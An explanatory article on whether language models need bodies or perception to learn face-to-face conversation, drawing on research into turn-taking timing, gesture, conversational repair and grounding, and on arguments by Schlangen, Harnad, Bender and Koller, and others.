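# Embodiment and face-to-face interaction in natural language processing

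## What is face-to-face language use, and what is claimed about models and bodies?

Face-to-face language use is talk between people who are in the same place, can perceive each other and can respond at once. Nearly all children first encounter language this way. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from written text. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds them, has also worked mostly on text. Researchers disagree about whether a program could learn to converse face to face from text alone, from recordings, or only with a body of its own.

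Two people are putting up a shelf. One reaches for a bracket and the other says, "Not that one, this one." The sentence works because both of them can see the brackets, the reaching hand and the speaker's finger, and because it comes before the first person has screwed in the wrong piece. A text-trained model, meaning one trained on text alone, receives only the words. It can infer that there are at least two things of the same kind and that someone has picked the wrong one or is about to, but not which one the speaker means. A transcript that notes gestures can still leave this out. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reprints a real exchange about a photograph of a flower patch, in which one person asks about the colour of "this flower" and the other checks by asking "You mean this one?" and pointing. The transcript records the gesture only as the word "pointing" in brackets,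 so a reader learns that somebody pointed, but not at which flower.

### A map of the situations in which people use language

*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) places situations of language use along two axes. The vertical axis is interactivity, which is highest at the bottom, where the addressee can interrupt, object, or change what the speaker was about to say. At the top, the addressee receives a finished product, such as a letter or a recorded message. The horizontal axis is how much context the participants share, which decreases from left to right.

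Each corner of the map has an example. Family members talking in person are at the bottom left, the face-to-face end of the map, with high interactivity and much shared context. Face-to-face talk in an institution, such as between a clerk and a member of the public, is at the bottom right because it is just as interactive but the two may know nothing about each other. Personal letters are at the top left because the writer can rely on years of acquaintance but cannot see the reader's reactions. Institutional writing is at the top right. One sentence in the paper mistakenly puts formal writing at the top left, but the figure and the rest of the prose put it on the right.

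Position on the map affects the language people use. A writer in the top-right corner has to prevent most misunderstandings in advance, because no reader will interrupt and few know the background. At the bottom of the map, people use a wider range of speech acts (things done by speaking, such as asking or promising), and many of these only manage the conversation. "Hang on" means little to someone who doesn't know what was happening when the speaker said it.

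Much of the discussion here began with Schlangen's observation that children and NLP move through kinds of language use in opposite directions. Children start with face-to-face talk with a parent or other caretaker and move outwards, reaching some regions, such as technical writing, only through schooling. NLP started from formal writing, as did its tests, and is moving the other way. SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, consists of written questions about written material, and by June 2023 the best program had scored 91.3 on it against a human baseline of 89.8. Schlangen replies that the large "general" test collections all sit in the top-right quadrant of the map. *Understanding Understanding In General, and in Large Language Models* (Schlangen, 2024) adds SuperGLUE and ChatGPT to that map to argue that the kind of language use NLP tests is neither the only kind nor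 the typical one.

It is much less clear what follows from the reversed order, which Schlangen says "does not have to mean anything". Humans find formal writing hard and chat easy. That could reflect something essential about language, or just the particular equipment humans learn with. If it is the equipment, a machine with different equipment might well learn the two in the opposite order. Schlangen calls this the acquisition puzzle and leaves it unsolved.

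The map also simplifies a lot. *A Framework for Comparing Language Experiences* (Rubin, 1978) had already proposed a space with eight dimensions, identified by comparing pairs of situations that differ in only one respect. For example, directions to a party given by telephone differ from directions recorded on a cassette in that the listener can ask questions. Rubin separated sharing a place from knowing one's audience, but Schlangen's horizontal axis combines them. Old friends on the telephone share a history but not a place, and the opposite is true of strangers at a bus stop. The distinction matters for machines because a program could plausibly acquire a history with its user through text, by keeping a record of earlier conversations, but sharing a place with the user is harder.

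The axes don't measure bodies either. Two sisters talking on the telephone are far down and far to the left, though neither can see the other. Speech programs have been moving down the map since 2023 without gaining bodies. For example, *DuplexAct* (2026) tests full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, on when to wait, stop or take a turn. It reports high success at stopping across different kinds of conversation, but the models wait less well in meetings.

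### Why conversation counts as the basic case

In 1981, the linguist Charles Fillmore called the language of face-to-face conversation "the basic and primary use of language" and held that every other use is best described by how it departs from that one. Fillmore thought this needed no defence, but Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gave one based on three criteria for a basic setting. First, it should exist in every human society, which rules out writing (Clark cites an estimate that about a sixth of the world's people could not read) and anything that depends on telephones or broadcasting. Second, it should need no special training, whereas most people find it hard to lecture or write an essay without practice. Third, it should be where children learn their first language. For the first two or three years, they learn almost entirely through conversation, and even with books, an adult reads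 aloud and checks what the child has understood. Clark adds that children "apparently" cannot learn a first language from radio or television alone.

Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes the same point about order, noting that many languages have no writing system and that speech or sign comes first both in the evolution of language and in a child's life. The evidence that conversation comes first is very strong, but it is evidence about people. Of Clark's three reasons, only the third, about learning, bears on what a machine would need, and Clark hedges it with "apparently".

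The term "face to face" covers several distinct properties. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may or may not give the two people using it. The table shows four of their seven media. It uses "typed chat" for their "terminal teleconference", in which two people type to each other at linked terminals.

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chat | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
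| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
| Visibility | They can see each other | yes | no | no | no |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives roughly as its sender produces it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at the same moment | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | yes | yes | yes | no |
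| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over the message | no | no | yes | yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change the message before the other sees it | no | no | no | yes |

Some cells are debatable. A modern chat window lets people rewrite a message before they send it, and Clark and Brennan count some typed chat as halfway revisable. Still, the table shows why a missing property changes behaviour. Saying "okay" in a room or on the telephone takes a listener almost no effort, because they can time it precisely to confirm something without interrupting. A typed "okay" is slow, tends to appear in the wrong place and may interrupt the other typist, so people use it less. Typing to a chatbot more or less fits the chat column.

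Copresence is also different from visibility. On a video call, each person can see the other's face but can't tell what the other is looking at, so listeners fail to identify what "this one" refers to more often than when both people are in the same room. A program that watches its user through a webcam has the same limitation.

### Two senses of "grounding" and three of "embodiment"

Much of the argument about models and bodies goes wrong over two words.

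In most NLP papers, "grounding" means symbol grounding, the link between words and the things, properties and actions they stand for. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*, a 2016 paper on agents that work alongside people, says that a hearer that has to act must connect words and phrases with its perceptions, its knowledge of the task and its goals. Clark and Brennan, by contrast, define conversational grounding as the process by which participants try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough "for current purposes". What they establish this way becomes part of their common ground, the things they take themselves to know or believe together.

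In the flower exchange, connecting "this flower" with a particular yellowish flower is symbol grounding, and asking "You mean this one?" before answering is conversational grounding. Either can easily occur without the other, and progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other. A camera program that correctly labels every mug on a table does some symbol grounding but no conversational grounding. Two colleagues who settle the wording of a contract by telephone do a great deal of conversational grounding with no object in view. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) lists the two separately among the demands that live, shared situations make on a participant.

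"Embodiment" means having a body that senses and acts, but researchers use the word for three different kinds of body. Only a physical robot shares a room with the person it talks to, so it can in principle look where the person looks and pick up an object they are discussing. An on-screen character has a face and perhaps hands, which a person can read much as on a video call, but it cannot pass anyone a screwdriver. An agent in a simulator has a body only inside a computer-generated world, where it may walk through rooms and open drawers, often with no other speaker present. This third kind is common in NLP. In the tasks Schlangen discusses under names such as "embodied question answering", a program receives language and carries out actions in a simulator. A result about one kind of body may not apply to the others.

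### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is nearly 1 and large when *p* is nearly 0. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Further training on example conversations and scored answers turns the model into a chatbot. For a multimodal model, developers also convert images, sound or video into numbers that the model can process along with the text. Training on text can lead a model to learn how people point if that helps it predict the next word of a novel. But the model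 learns this only from the words, and nearly all of its training happens before it talks to anybody, whereas a child learns while talking.

### What Schlangen's footnote reports

People who hold that models need bodies could easily read too much into Schlangen's footnote to the sentence about NLP starting from formal writing. Schlangen notes that NLP has a renewed interest in "embodied" language use, with the word in quotation marks, and some small interactions with the neighbouring field of social robotics, which studies and builds robots that deal with people socially. Beyond those, Schlangen sees "little work on actual embodiment" from which models of talk between people in the same room might come.

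That describes the state of a research field in 2023. It implies that work with actual bodies could lead to such models, but it does not imply that nothing else could, or say that a model without a body is unable to learn. Schlangen's other papers from the same year support this reading. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) allows that even general-purpose language models might attempt tests of situated language, provided developers can represent the necessary information in the right form. The paper on situated agents raises the possibility that learning requires real interaction with capable speakers only as an "if", and it concerns a partner, not a body. Schlangen does doubt that language models can understand language, as opposed to modelling how understanding works, mostly because somebody has to take responsibility for an answer and give reasons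 for it when challenged.

### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that text is not enough. Schlangen's dialogue-games paper illustrates it with a person and a household robot assembling furniture. The person looks at a screw, wondering whether it is the right type, and the robot says, "no, the other one", answering a question nobody asked aloud. Later the person asks for "the torx", and the robot hands one over and adds, "That's a torx then?", having apparently just learned the word. Schlangen calls such features "unlikely" to turn up in text written by a single author, but novels and film scripts are full of fragments and misunderstandings. The weak claim therefore has to be that text contains too little of this, or is too detached from the scene, to learn it from.

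The middle claim is that a model needs sound and vision. On this view, it must hear the stress on "this" and see the finger, but it could get both from recordings or from a microphone and a camera, without limbs or a place of its own in the room. Neither sense is essential for humans, since deaf signers converse face to face without sound and blind people do so without sight. The claim is therefore better read as being about perceptual signals in general.

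The strong claim is that the model needs a body of its own, by which its defenders usually mean more than sensors. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) discusses the view that language is an embodied, social activity in which each utterance changes what the participants can do next, exposes the speaker to consequences, and so shapes how that speaker talks later. On this view, a system with nothing at stake lacks part of what speaking is. The paper also distinguishes competence (recognising and producing linguistic forms) and use (putting them to work in a task) from agency, which arises when linguistic acts and their consequences become part of the agent's own continuing formation. Someone could accept this account of agency and still expect a program without a body to handle "Not that one, this one" well. To apply the strong claim to face-to-face conversation, its defenders need to show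 that competence or use also depends on having a body.

All three are claims about learning, which are easy to confuse with claims about taking part in a conversation. A chatbot without a camera cannot tell which bracket "this one" refers to, however it was trained. A carpenter on the telephone cannot tell either, despite fully understanding the phrase, because the carpenter cannot see the shelf. A model that fails at face-to-face talk may likewise lack only a view of the scene, or it may have missed something in training that a camera would not now supply. If a test withholds the scene from the model, its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

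## What do people do face to face that a transcript leaves out?

A transcript keeps the words of a conversation and their order. The table breaks down ten seconds of the shelf assembly to show what else happens. The scene is invented, but its timings are close to those researchers have measured in real conversations. Mara and Joe have leant the shelf's side panel against a wall. Two curved brackets, which they started calling "bananas" a few minutes ago, are on the floor. The brackets are mirror images, so only one fits this panel.

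| | 0.0–1.5 s | 1.6–2.9 s | 3.0–3.8 s | 3.9–5.9 s | 6.0–8.0 s | 8.0–10.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's words | "Can you pass me a banana?" | "Not that one, this one." | | "And it goes in there, lip up." | "Is that straight?" | "Okay." |
| Joe's words | | | "This?" | "Mm-hm." | | "Sort of." |
| Timing | Joe's hand moves before Mara says "banana" | Mara's finger is in place 0.3 s before "this" | Joe starts 0.1 s after Mara stops | "Mm-hm" overlaps with "in there" | 1.1 s of silence after the question | Joe's hand is already tilted when he speaks |
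| Gaze, face and head | Mara looks at the empty holes in the panel, and Joe follows her gaze | Mara looks at Joe's hand, Joe at her finger | Joe looks up with raised eyebrows, and Mara nods | Both look at the upper hole | Mara looks at Joe, who squints at the bracket | Both look at the bracket |
| Hands | Joe reaches for the nearer bracket | Mara points at the farther one, and Joe's hand stops | Joe touches the farther bracket | Joe hands it over, and Mara points it at the upper hole | Mara reaches for the screwdriver, and Joe starts tilting a flat hand to the left | Mara turns the bracket |
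| Objects | Two brackets on the floor | No change | No change | The farther bracket goes from Joe to Mara | The bracket is in the upper hole | The bracket moves a few degrees |

### How fast people reply

Joe's "This?" comes a tenth of a second after Mara stops talking, which is not unusual. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) measured how quickly people answered yes/no questions in video recordings of informal talk in ten languages, including major world languages and languages of small indigenous communities. The average gap ranged from 7 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) in Japanese to 468 ms in Danish, and all ten averages were within 250 ms of the overall mean of 229 ms. According to a later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, people in every language answered faster when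 they were confirming rather than disconfirming, when the answer included a nod or other visible movement, and when the questioner was looking at them.

The measured gap between turns depends partly on what researchers count. Stivers and colleagues got 236 ms for English, while earlier work had put it between 410 and 480 ms. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, cites a study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld with an average of 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 ms over 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian language, although the methods were different. About 200 ms is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't universal.

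Preparing even one word takes longer than the usual gap between turns. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews experiments in which people name pictures. They start speaking about 600 ms after seeing the picture. They take about 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word, and 350 ms to work out its sounds and prepare to pronounce them. Describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball, takes about 1,500 ms. If people only began planning when the other person had finished, gaps would be at least three times as long as they usually are. Levinson and Torreira conclude that people predict where a turn is going, plan their reply while still listening, and hold it back until they notice signs that the turn is ending, such as a lengthened last syllable.

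Heldner and Edlund, two speech researchers, objected that people might start speaking in reaction to silence, since over 40% of the speaker changes in their recordings came after a gap of more than 200 ms. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 ms to recognize a silence as a gap, because consonants like "p" and "t" also contain short silences. Choosing between even two ready-made answers takes another 350 ms. A reply to silence would therefore take about 550 ms, but 70 to 82% of the speaker changes in the same recordings came within 500 ms. Some slow replies may well be reactions to silence, but most replies are too fast for that.

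A quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues, which Levinson and Torreira also describe, tested this more directly by recording people's brain activity. Some questions gave the answer away early, such as "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?", and others only at the end. Signs of preparing to speak appeared within half a second of the point where a person could know the answer, even when the question had a second or more left. Joe does much the same when he reaches for a bracket before he has heard "banana".

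Replies normally come so fast that a late one means something. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one telephone call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and then answers himself, "Probably not." Conversation analysts therefore write the length of silences into their transcripts, but ordinary transcripts leave it out. Mara reaches for the screwdriver during Joe's silence because she already suspects the bracket isn't straight.

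Children take turns making sounds with their carers before they learn their first words. At three months, the gaps between turns last about 1.5 seconds, and they shrink to about 800 ms over the next few months. The gaps grow again in toddlers, presumably because producing language is hard.

### Talking at the same time

Transcripts also show overlapping speech as if people had spoken one after the other. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 telephone conversations in English, about 38 hours. Both people talked at once only 3.8% of the time, but 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "yeah". Speakers don't treat these as interruptions, because a listener who says "mm-hm" is passing up the chance to take a turn. Joe says "mm-hm" to encourage Mara to carry on while she is still explaining where the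 bracket goes. In print it comes after her sentence and looks like an answer to it.

Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, labelled audio calls between people who were comparing two slightly different pictures. In one call, a speaker says that something has "like two shapes", the partner says "yeah", and the speaker says "like two polygon shapes". In the transcript, the last line could well be a correction. The researchers realised only when they listened closely that the partner had interrupted and the speaker was just finishing the sentence.

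### Dealing with trouble

When Joe asks "This?", he is checking that he has understood before he acts. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) searched 48.5 hours of video for cases where the listener started a repair. The video covered 12 languages on five continents, including Argentine Sign Language, and showed families and friends talking, often while eating, preparing food or playing games. They found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

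Listeners in all 12 languages had the same three ways of signalling trouble, which together made up 92% of cases. They could ask "Huh?", which leaves open what went wrong, ask "Who?", which picks out the missing part, or offer an interpretation to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" People were as specific as they could be, even though saying "Huh?" every time would have been easier for them and left the work to the other person. The researchers estimated the chance of a "Huh?" at 39% in good conditions, rising to 78% with noise and 76% when the listener was busy with something else.

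A word-for-word transcript keeps much of this. Nearly half of the signals repeated some or all of what the other person had just said, so the words often show where the trouble was. Edited writing keeps far less, because its authors have to prevent misunderstandings in advance. The rate comes from relaxed talk among people who know each other well, and it may be quite different in a job interview.

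### Hands, faces and gaze

Raised eyebrows can mark a question or show that a listener hasn't understood, so some repair never appears in a transcript. Holler and Levinson (2019), in *Multimodal Language Processing in Human Communication*, list many other movements with fairly stable meanings. An upturned open palm can offer a point or invite a reply. Someone who looks away with furrowed or raised eyebrows is usually showing that an answer will take a moment. A blink can signal that the listener has heard enough to understand.

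The article, an opinion piece, explains why all this ought to be hard work for a listener. The listener has to ignore meaningless movements, such as scratching an arm or picking up a drink, and match the meaningful ones with the right words, although the two rarely occur at the same time. A speaker's lips can start moving as much as 300 ms before the sound, and a gesture that refers to something can come from several hundred milliseconds to several seconds before the corresponding word.

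Gestures seem to speed up listeners' replies. Holler, Kendrick and Levinson (2017), in *Processing language in face-to-face conversation*, filmed seven groups of three English speakers who knew each other, and found 281 questions with responses. Speakers accompanied 61% of the questions with a movement of the hand or head. The gap before the reply was most often about 200 ms after questions without a gesture, and about zero after questions with one. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for pitch, loudness and the questioner's gaze, although they had no usable gaze data for about half the questions.

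This doesn't prove that gestures cause faster replies, because people may gesture more with questions that are easy to answer. In *Gestures speed up responses to questions*, ter Bekke, Drijvers and Holler (2024) addressed this by showing 60 Dutch speakers videos of an actress asking yes/no questions. Each question had two versions with identical sound, but in one she also made a matching gesture, such as typing in the air. People answered by pressing a button, and were about 50 ms faster when they saw the gesture, with no loss of accuracy. Gestures do seem to help, but this effect is only about a sixth of the difference in real conversations. ter Bekke and colleagues suggest that gestures may work better in live interaction, but part of the larger difference could equally come from the questions themselves. Earlier experiments on the subject had mixed results.

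It isn't clear how gestures help. In *Hand Gestures Have Predictive Potential During Conversation*, ter Bekke, Drijvers and Holler (2024) studied 34 pairs of Dutch acquaintances and found that gestures which depict or point to something typically start before the matching word. This could let the listener predict the word before hearing it. But a longer head start didn't go with a faster reply, and the button-press experiment gave the same result.

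Most gestures help manage the conversation rather than depict something. In the three-person conversations that Holler and colleagues filmed, 82% of the gestures did this, and only 20 of the 266 gestures that went with questions were pointing. Those people were just chatting, so two people with brackets on the floor between them would surely point much more.

### A list of what the task demands

Partners also settle on names that an outsider wouldn't understand, such as "banana". Schlangen cites *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (Brennan and Clark, 1996) for the observation that sorting out a misunderstanding can set a precedent, such as an odd way of referring to an object that the two people then keep using. A transcript that goes back far enough can record the choice of name, but the words "let's call these bananas" don't show what "these" are.

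Schlangen puts naming, repair and the rest into one scheme by asking what people need to do to take part in face-to-face talk, whereas researchers in NLP usually ask what programs can almost do already. The scheme draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. It starts by describing the situation as "a direct, purposeful encounter of free and independent, but similar agents". Neither person can force the other to understand, so they have to check. Time passes for both of them, so one can act while the other is talking. They can use only what their bodies can produce and perceive at that moment. Each can assume that the other sees and knows roughly the same things, but they can find out how far this is true only by talking.

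Schlangen uses this to derive five things that an agent must represent and four processes that connect the agent to the current moment. The table lists the five representations first.

| Part of the scheme | What it covers | In the shelf scene |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The words and grammar of a language and the intentions they express | "Can you pass me…?" is a request |
| World model | General knowledge | Brackets hold up shelves and have to fit |
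| Situation model | The scene itself, any scene the people are talking about, and their social relationship | There are two brackets within Joe's reach |
| Discourse model | What the people have said and how it connects | "It" is the bracket they have just chosen |
| Agent model | What each person believes and wants | Joe hasn't noticed that the brackets differ |
| Incremental processing | Updating these representations while the other person is still talking or acting | Joe reaches early, and Mara corrects him in mid-reach |
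| Conversational grounding | Establishing that both have understood | "This?" and Mara's nod |
| Incremental learning | Picking up names, words and facts along the way | Calling the brackets "bananas" |
| Multimodal grounding | Linking words to things in view, and taking in gestures and faces | "This one" is the bracket that Mara's finger picks out |

A "language model" here is a speaker's knowledge of a language, not a program. Schlangen illustrates the agent model, perhaps the least obvious item on the list, with someone who is offered coffee and replies, "It's late." The reply could mean yes or no, depending on whether that person wants to stay awake. In the dialogue-games paper, Schlangen says that the language and world models change rarely, while the situation, discourse and agent models change all the time.

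The processes also depend on each other. A listener can only nod halfway through a sentence if they are interpreting it as they hear it, so conversational grounding in its usual form needs incremental processing. A program that waits for the end of each turn can still ask "Which one?", but it can't stop Joe while his hand is still moving.

A program with no body, only a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker, could handle most of the parts on the list. It could correct Joe's choice of bracket, though it would have to describe the right one instead of pointing, and it couldn't take the bracket from him. Schlangen writes that the participants must rely on what they can do with their bodies, but the paper expressly makes no recommendation about how to build any of the parts.

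### Deleting everything but the words

Suppose a transcript keeps only the words and the speakers' names. Mara asks for a banana and says, "Not that one, this one." Joe asks, "This?" Mara says it goes in there, lip up, and Joe says, "Mm-hm." She asks whether it is straight. Joe says, "Sort of," and she says, "Okay."

A reader can still work out quite a lot from the transcript. Mara wants Joe to pass her something, and he was going for the wrong one. "Lip up" makes it unlikely that they are talking about fruit. The missing nod matters little, because Mara carries on as if the answer to "This?" was yes. A model trained on text could plausibly make all of these inferences too.

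A reader of the transcript has to guess at other meanings. "Mm-hm" might mean that Joe agrees, that he has understood, or that he has just put the bracket in. "Sort of" could be a cheerful "close enough", but it came after more than a second of silence and was nearer to "no".

Other information can't be recovered from the transcript at all. A reader can't tell which bracket or which hole they meant, or that the bracket leans to the left. Joe showed the lean only with his hand, and neither of them mentioned it because they could both see it. Someone who had to finish the shelf from the transcript would get stuck at these points.

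A fuller transcript could put some of this back. Silences are easy to write down, and so is "Joe tilts his hand to the left", but pointing is harder. "Mara points" helps no more than the word "pointing" did in the flower transcript, and "Mara points at the farther bracket" helps only because whoever wrote the transcript has already worked out what she was pointing at. Joe had to work that out himself, whereas a model trained on the fuller transcript would be given only the answer.

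### Managing without a channel

Blind people and deaf signers show that no single channel is indispensable. Levinson and Torreira report that people take turns faster on the telephone than face to face, so although gestures may speed up replies, fast conversation doesn't depend on them. Perhaps callers hurry because a silence is more worrying when you can't see that the other person is thinking.

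Signers seem to reply about as quickly as speakers do. De Vos, Torreira and Levinson (2015), in *Turn-timing in signed conversations*, timed 190 questions and answers in conversations among 16 signers of Sign Language of the Netherlands. The average gap was 307 ms, well within the range for spoken languages. That figure counts only the stroke, the part of the movement that carries the sign's content. When the researchers also counted raising the hands beforehand and holding or lowering them afterwards, the answer began on average 812 ms before the question was over. De Vos and colleagues argue that studies of speech leave out preparation as well, such as breathing in. The comparison isn't perfect, because according to Levinson and Torreira the ten-language study did count audible breaths, but counting only the stroke seems fairer than counting every movement of the hands.

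People can do without a channel, such as sight, partly because they know it is missing. On the telephone, Mara would have asked for "the one with the lip on the left", and Joe would have told her which way the bracket was leaning. Someone might be able to build the shelf from a transcript of that call. In the room, they left these details unsaid because they could see them, so the transcript of that conversation omits them.

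## Why might a model trained on text be unable to learn face-to-face language?

Nobody could finish Mara and Joe's shelf from a transcript alone, but that doesn't show that a model trained on an enormous amount of text couldn't learn to talk as they do. Several researchers have given reasons to think it couldn't, but most were writing about meaning or understanding in general, so even a sound argument may not apply to conversation between people in the same room.

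### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The symbol grounding argument is older than today's language models. In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. The programs he had in mind combined symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. A person may read the output as a statement about horses, but that meaning comes from the reader, as it does with a book.

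Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings, never to what any of them stands for. Harnad considered this difficult for a person who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by using their own language and knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language.

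Harnad's proposed solution starts with perception. A system first forms copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, so that it can name a horse when it sees one. Once it has learned some names this way, it can learn others from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad thought neural networks, which now include language models, were a natural candidate for learning the features.

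Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applies the argument to language models in a dialogue with GPT-4. Somebody stranded on an island where the only food is mushrooms can learn which kinds are safe by trying them. Somebody else could also describe the safe ones, but the description helps only if the listener knows what its words for colours, shapes and smells refer to. Using dictionaries for adults, Harnad and colleagues calculated that a person would need to know only about 1,000 words before a dictionary could define all the others. A text-trained model hasn't connected even these words to what they refer to, so in Harnad's view no amount of reading can ground the rest.

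*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still defends this argument, claiming that a system whose representations have only statistical links to one another does not represent the meanings of its symbols, even if its output looks right.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that language models face a version of Harnad's problem but argue that people use "grounding" for five different things. A word can be linked to something in the world, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what a conversation partner means by it, or to an entry in a database. Only the link to the world makes a word refer to anything. A system that connects "dog" to a stored image of a dog has connected one representation to another, and something still has to make the image refer to dogs.

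On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, grounding depends on both cause and history. An internal state must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information. The state must also have acquired the function of tracking the thing through learning or evolution, so that it can misrepresent it. They believe some text-trained models can meet these conditions, especially after further training on people's ratings of their answers. They conclude that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for this kind of grounding.

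This is a good reply to the claim that a text-trained model's words can't be about anything, but it does much less to show that such a model could learn face-to-face language. Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly leave open whether models understand language, and a model whose word "bracket" is about brackets still can't identify which one Mara is pointing at.

Harnad also says that ungrounded models do surprisingly well, and the 2025 dialogue offers some "hunches" about why. The simplest is that the people who wrote the training text had grounded their words, so the model benefits indirectly from their experience. Another is that the pattern of what people do and don't say, across billions of sentences, may resemble the world they describe. Neural networks' internal representations of different categories also become more distinct during learning, much as people see things as more different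 once they have learned to sort them. Harnad admits these are guesses, but if they are right, a model could learn a great deal about conversation without grounding any words in Harnad's sense.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't give a suitable answer if somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult.

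Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to achieve by saying it. A language model sees only the form during training, so they argue that this training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Pavlick, 2023, *Symbols and grounding in large language models*).

The catapult example is less convincing now than it once was. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this, so in their retelling the castaways might never notice the change. The remaining claim is that something is missing even when every answer is good.

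Pavlick replies by separating the need for communicative intent from the need for contact with the world, which critics of language models tend to combine. Many linguists and cognitive scientists think that symbols get much of their meaning from their role in thinking, and that communication is secondary. Someone who invents a notation to work out a problem means something by it even if they never plan to show it to anyone.

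People can understand words without direct contact with what they describe. They understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" without having a baby to point to. Pavlick's readers can also refer to her grandmother, Jean, although hardly any of them have met Jean. They got the name from somebody who knows her, and a language model gets its words in the same way, from what people have written. Pavlick doesn't insist that these theories are correct, but argues that because informed people disagree about them, we can't rule language models out in advance for lacking grounding.

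Pavlick's reply works for "Jean Pavlick" but less well for "this one". A name keeps its connection to a person as it passes between speakers, whereas "this" can refer to a different bracket each time someone says it. If a castaway telegraphed "Not that one, this one", the octopus wouldn't know what to do, but neither would the other castaway, who speaks perfect English. The story therefore shows something about what people can do over a cable, but it is much less clear that it shows what the octopus can't learn. Pavlick's article doesn't settle this, because it discusses how adults understand language, not how anyone learns it.

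### Radio, television and other people

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) treats learning as the main issue. It describes five "world scopes", each giving a learner more to learn from than the one before.

| World scope | What the learner has | Why the previous scope falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A small, carefully prepared collection of text | |
| 2. Internet | Potentially everything people have written | Small collections miss too much of the language |
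| 3. Perception | Sights, sounds and touch as well | Writers leave out what they expect everyone to have seen and heard |
| 4. Embodiment | Actions and their results | A viewer can't test a guess by trying something |
| 5. Social | Dealings with other people | A learner has to find out what its words do to others |

Bisk and colleagues sum up the last three steps by saying that you can't learn language from the radio, from a television or by yourself. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner may read that oranges and baseballs both roll, and may see on video how easily each one squashes. Someone who has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball feel alike in weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have peel and are good to eat. They expect that even a learner with endless video probably couldn't say whether a ceramic or a paper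 plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. The social step adds the consequences of speaking to other people, as when a toddler tells somebody "You're so lame!" and learns the force of the word from what happens next.

Part of their case rested on the models of 2020, which they thought were reaching diminishing returns, and that part is now out of date. Tests are needed to find out how much a model can learn about plates and oranges by reading. Even if it can't learn enough, it doesn't need any experience of throwing plates to follow where Mara is pointing.

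The order of the scopes is also open to question. Each scope includes all the previous ones, so a learner needs a body before it can have a partner. But the test that Bisk and colleagues propose for the social scope is that the learner can't achieve its goals without a human's cooperation, and a program that negotiates by typing could pass that test without a body. They would probably object that such a program lacks social standing, which they also expect at this level, but that is a different requirement from having a body.

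The paper cites evidence that children need perception as well as speech, and that they have trouble applying what they learn from books and tablets to solid objects. This evidence is about learners with a child's brain and only a few years of experience. The paper uses "embodiment" to mean acting in a situation, and its examples include simple grid worlds and simulated houses. So even if nobody can learn language from a television, it wouldn't follow that a model needs a physical robot.

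### Can a data set contain a language?

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, think the people who build language models mistakenly assume that a language is a finished thing a model could capture in full, and that data can contain everything essential about it. Birhane and McGann follow the enactive approach in cognitive science, which explains the mind through what living beings do to keep themselves going. On this view, language is an activity that includes gestures, tones of voice, pauses, hesitations and whatever people leave unsaid, so no collection of text can capture all of it, however large the collection is.

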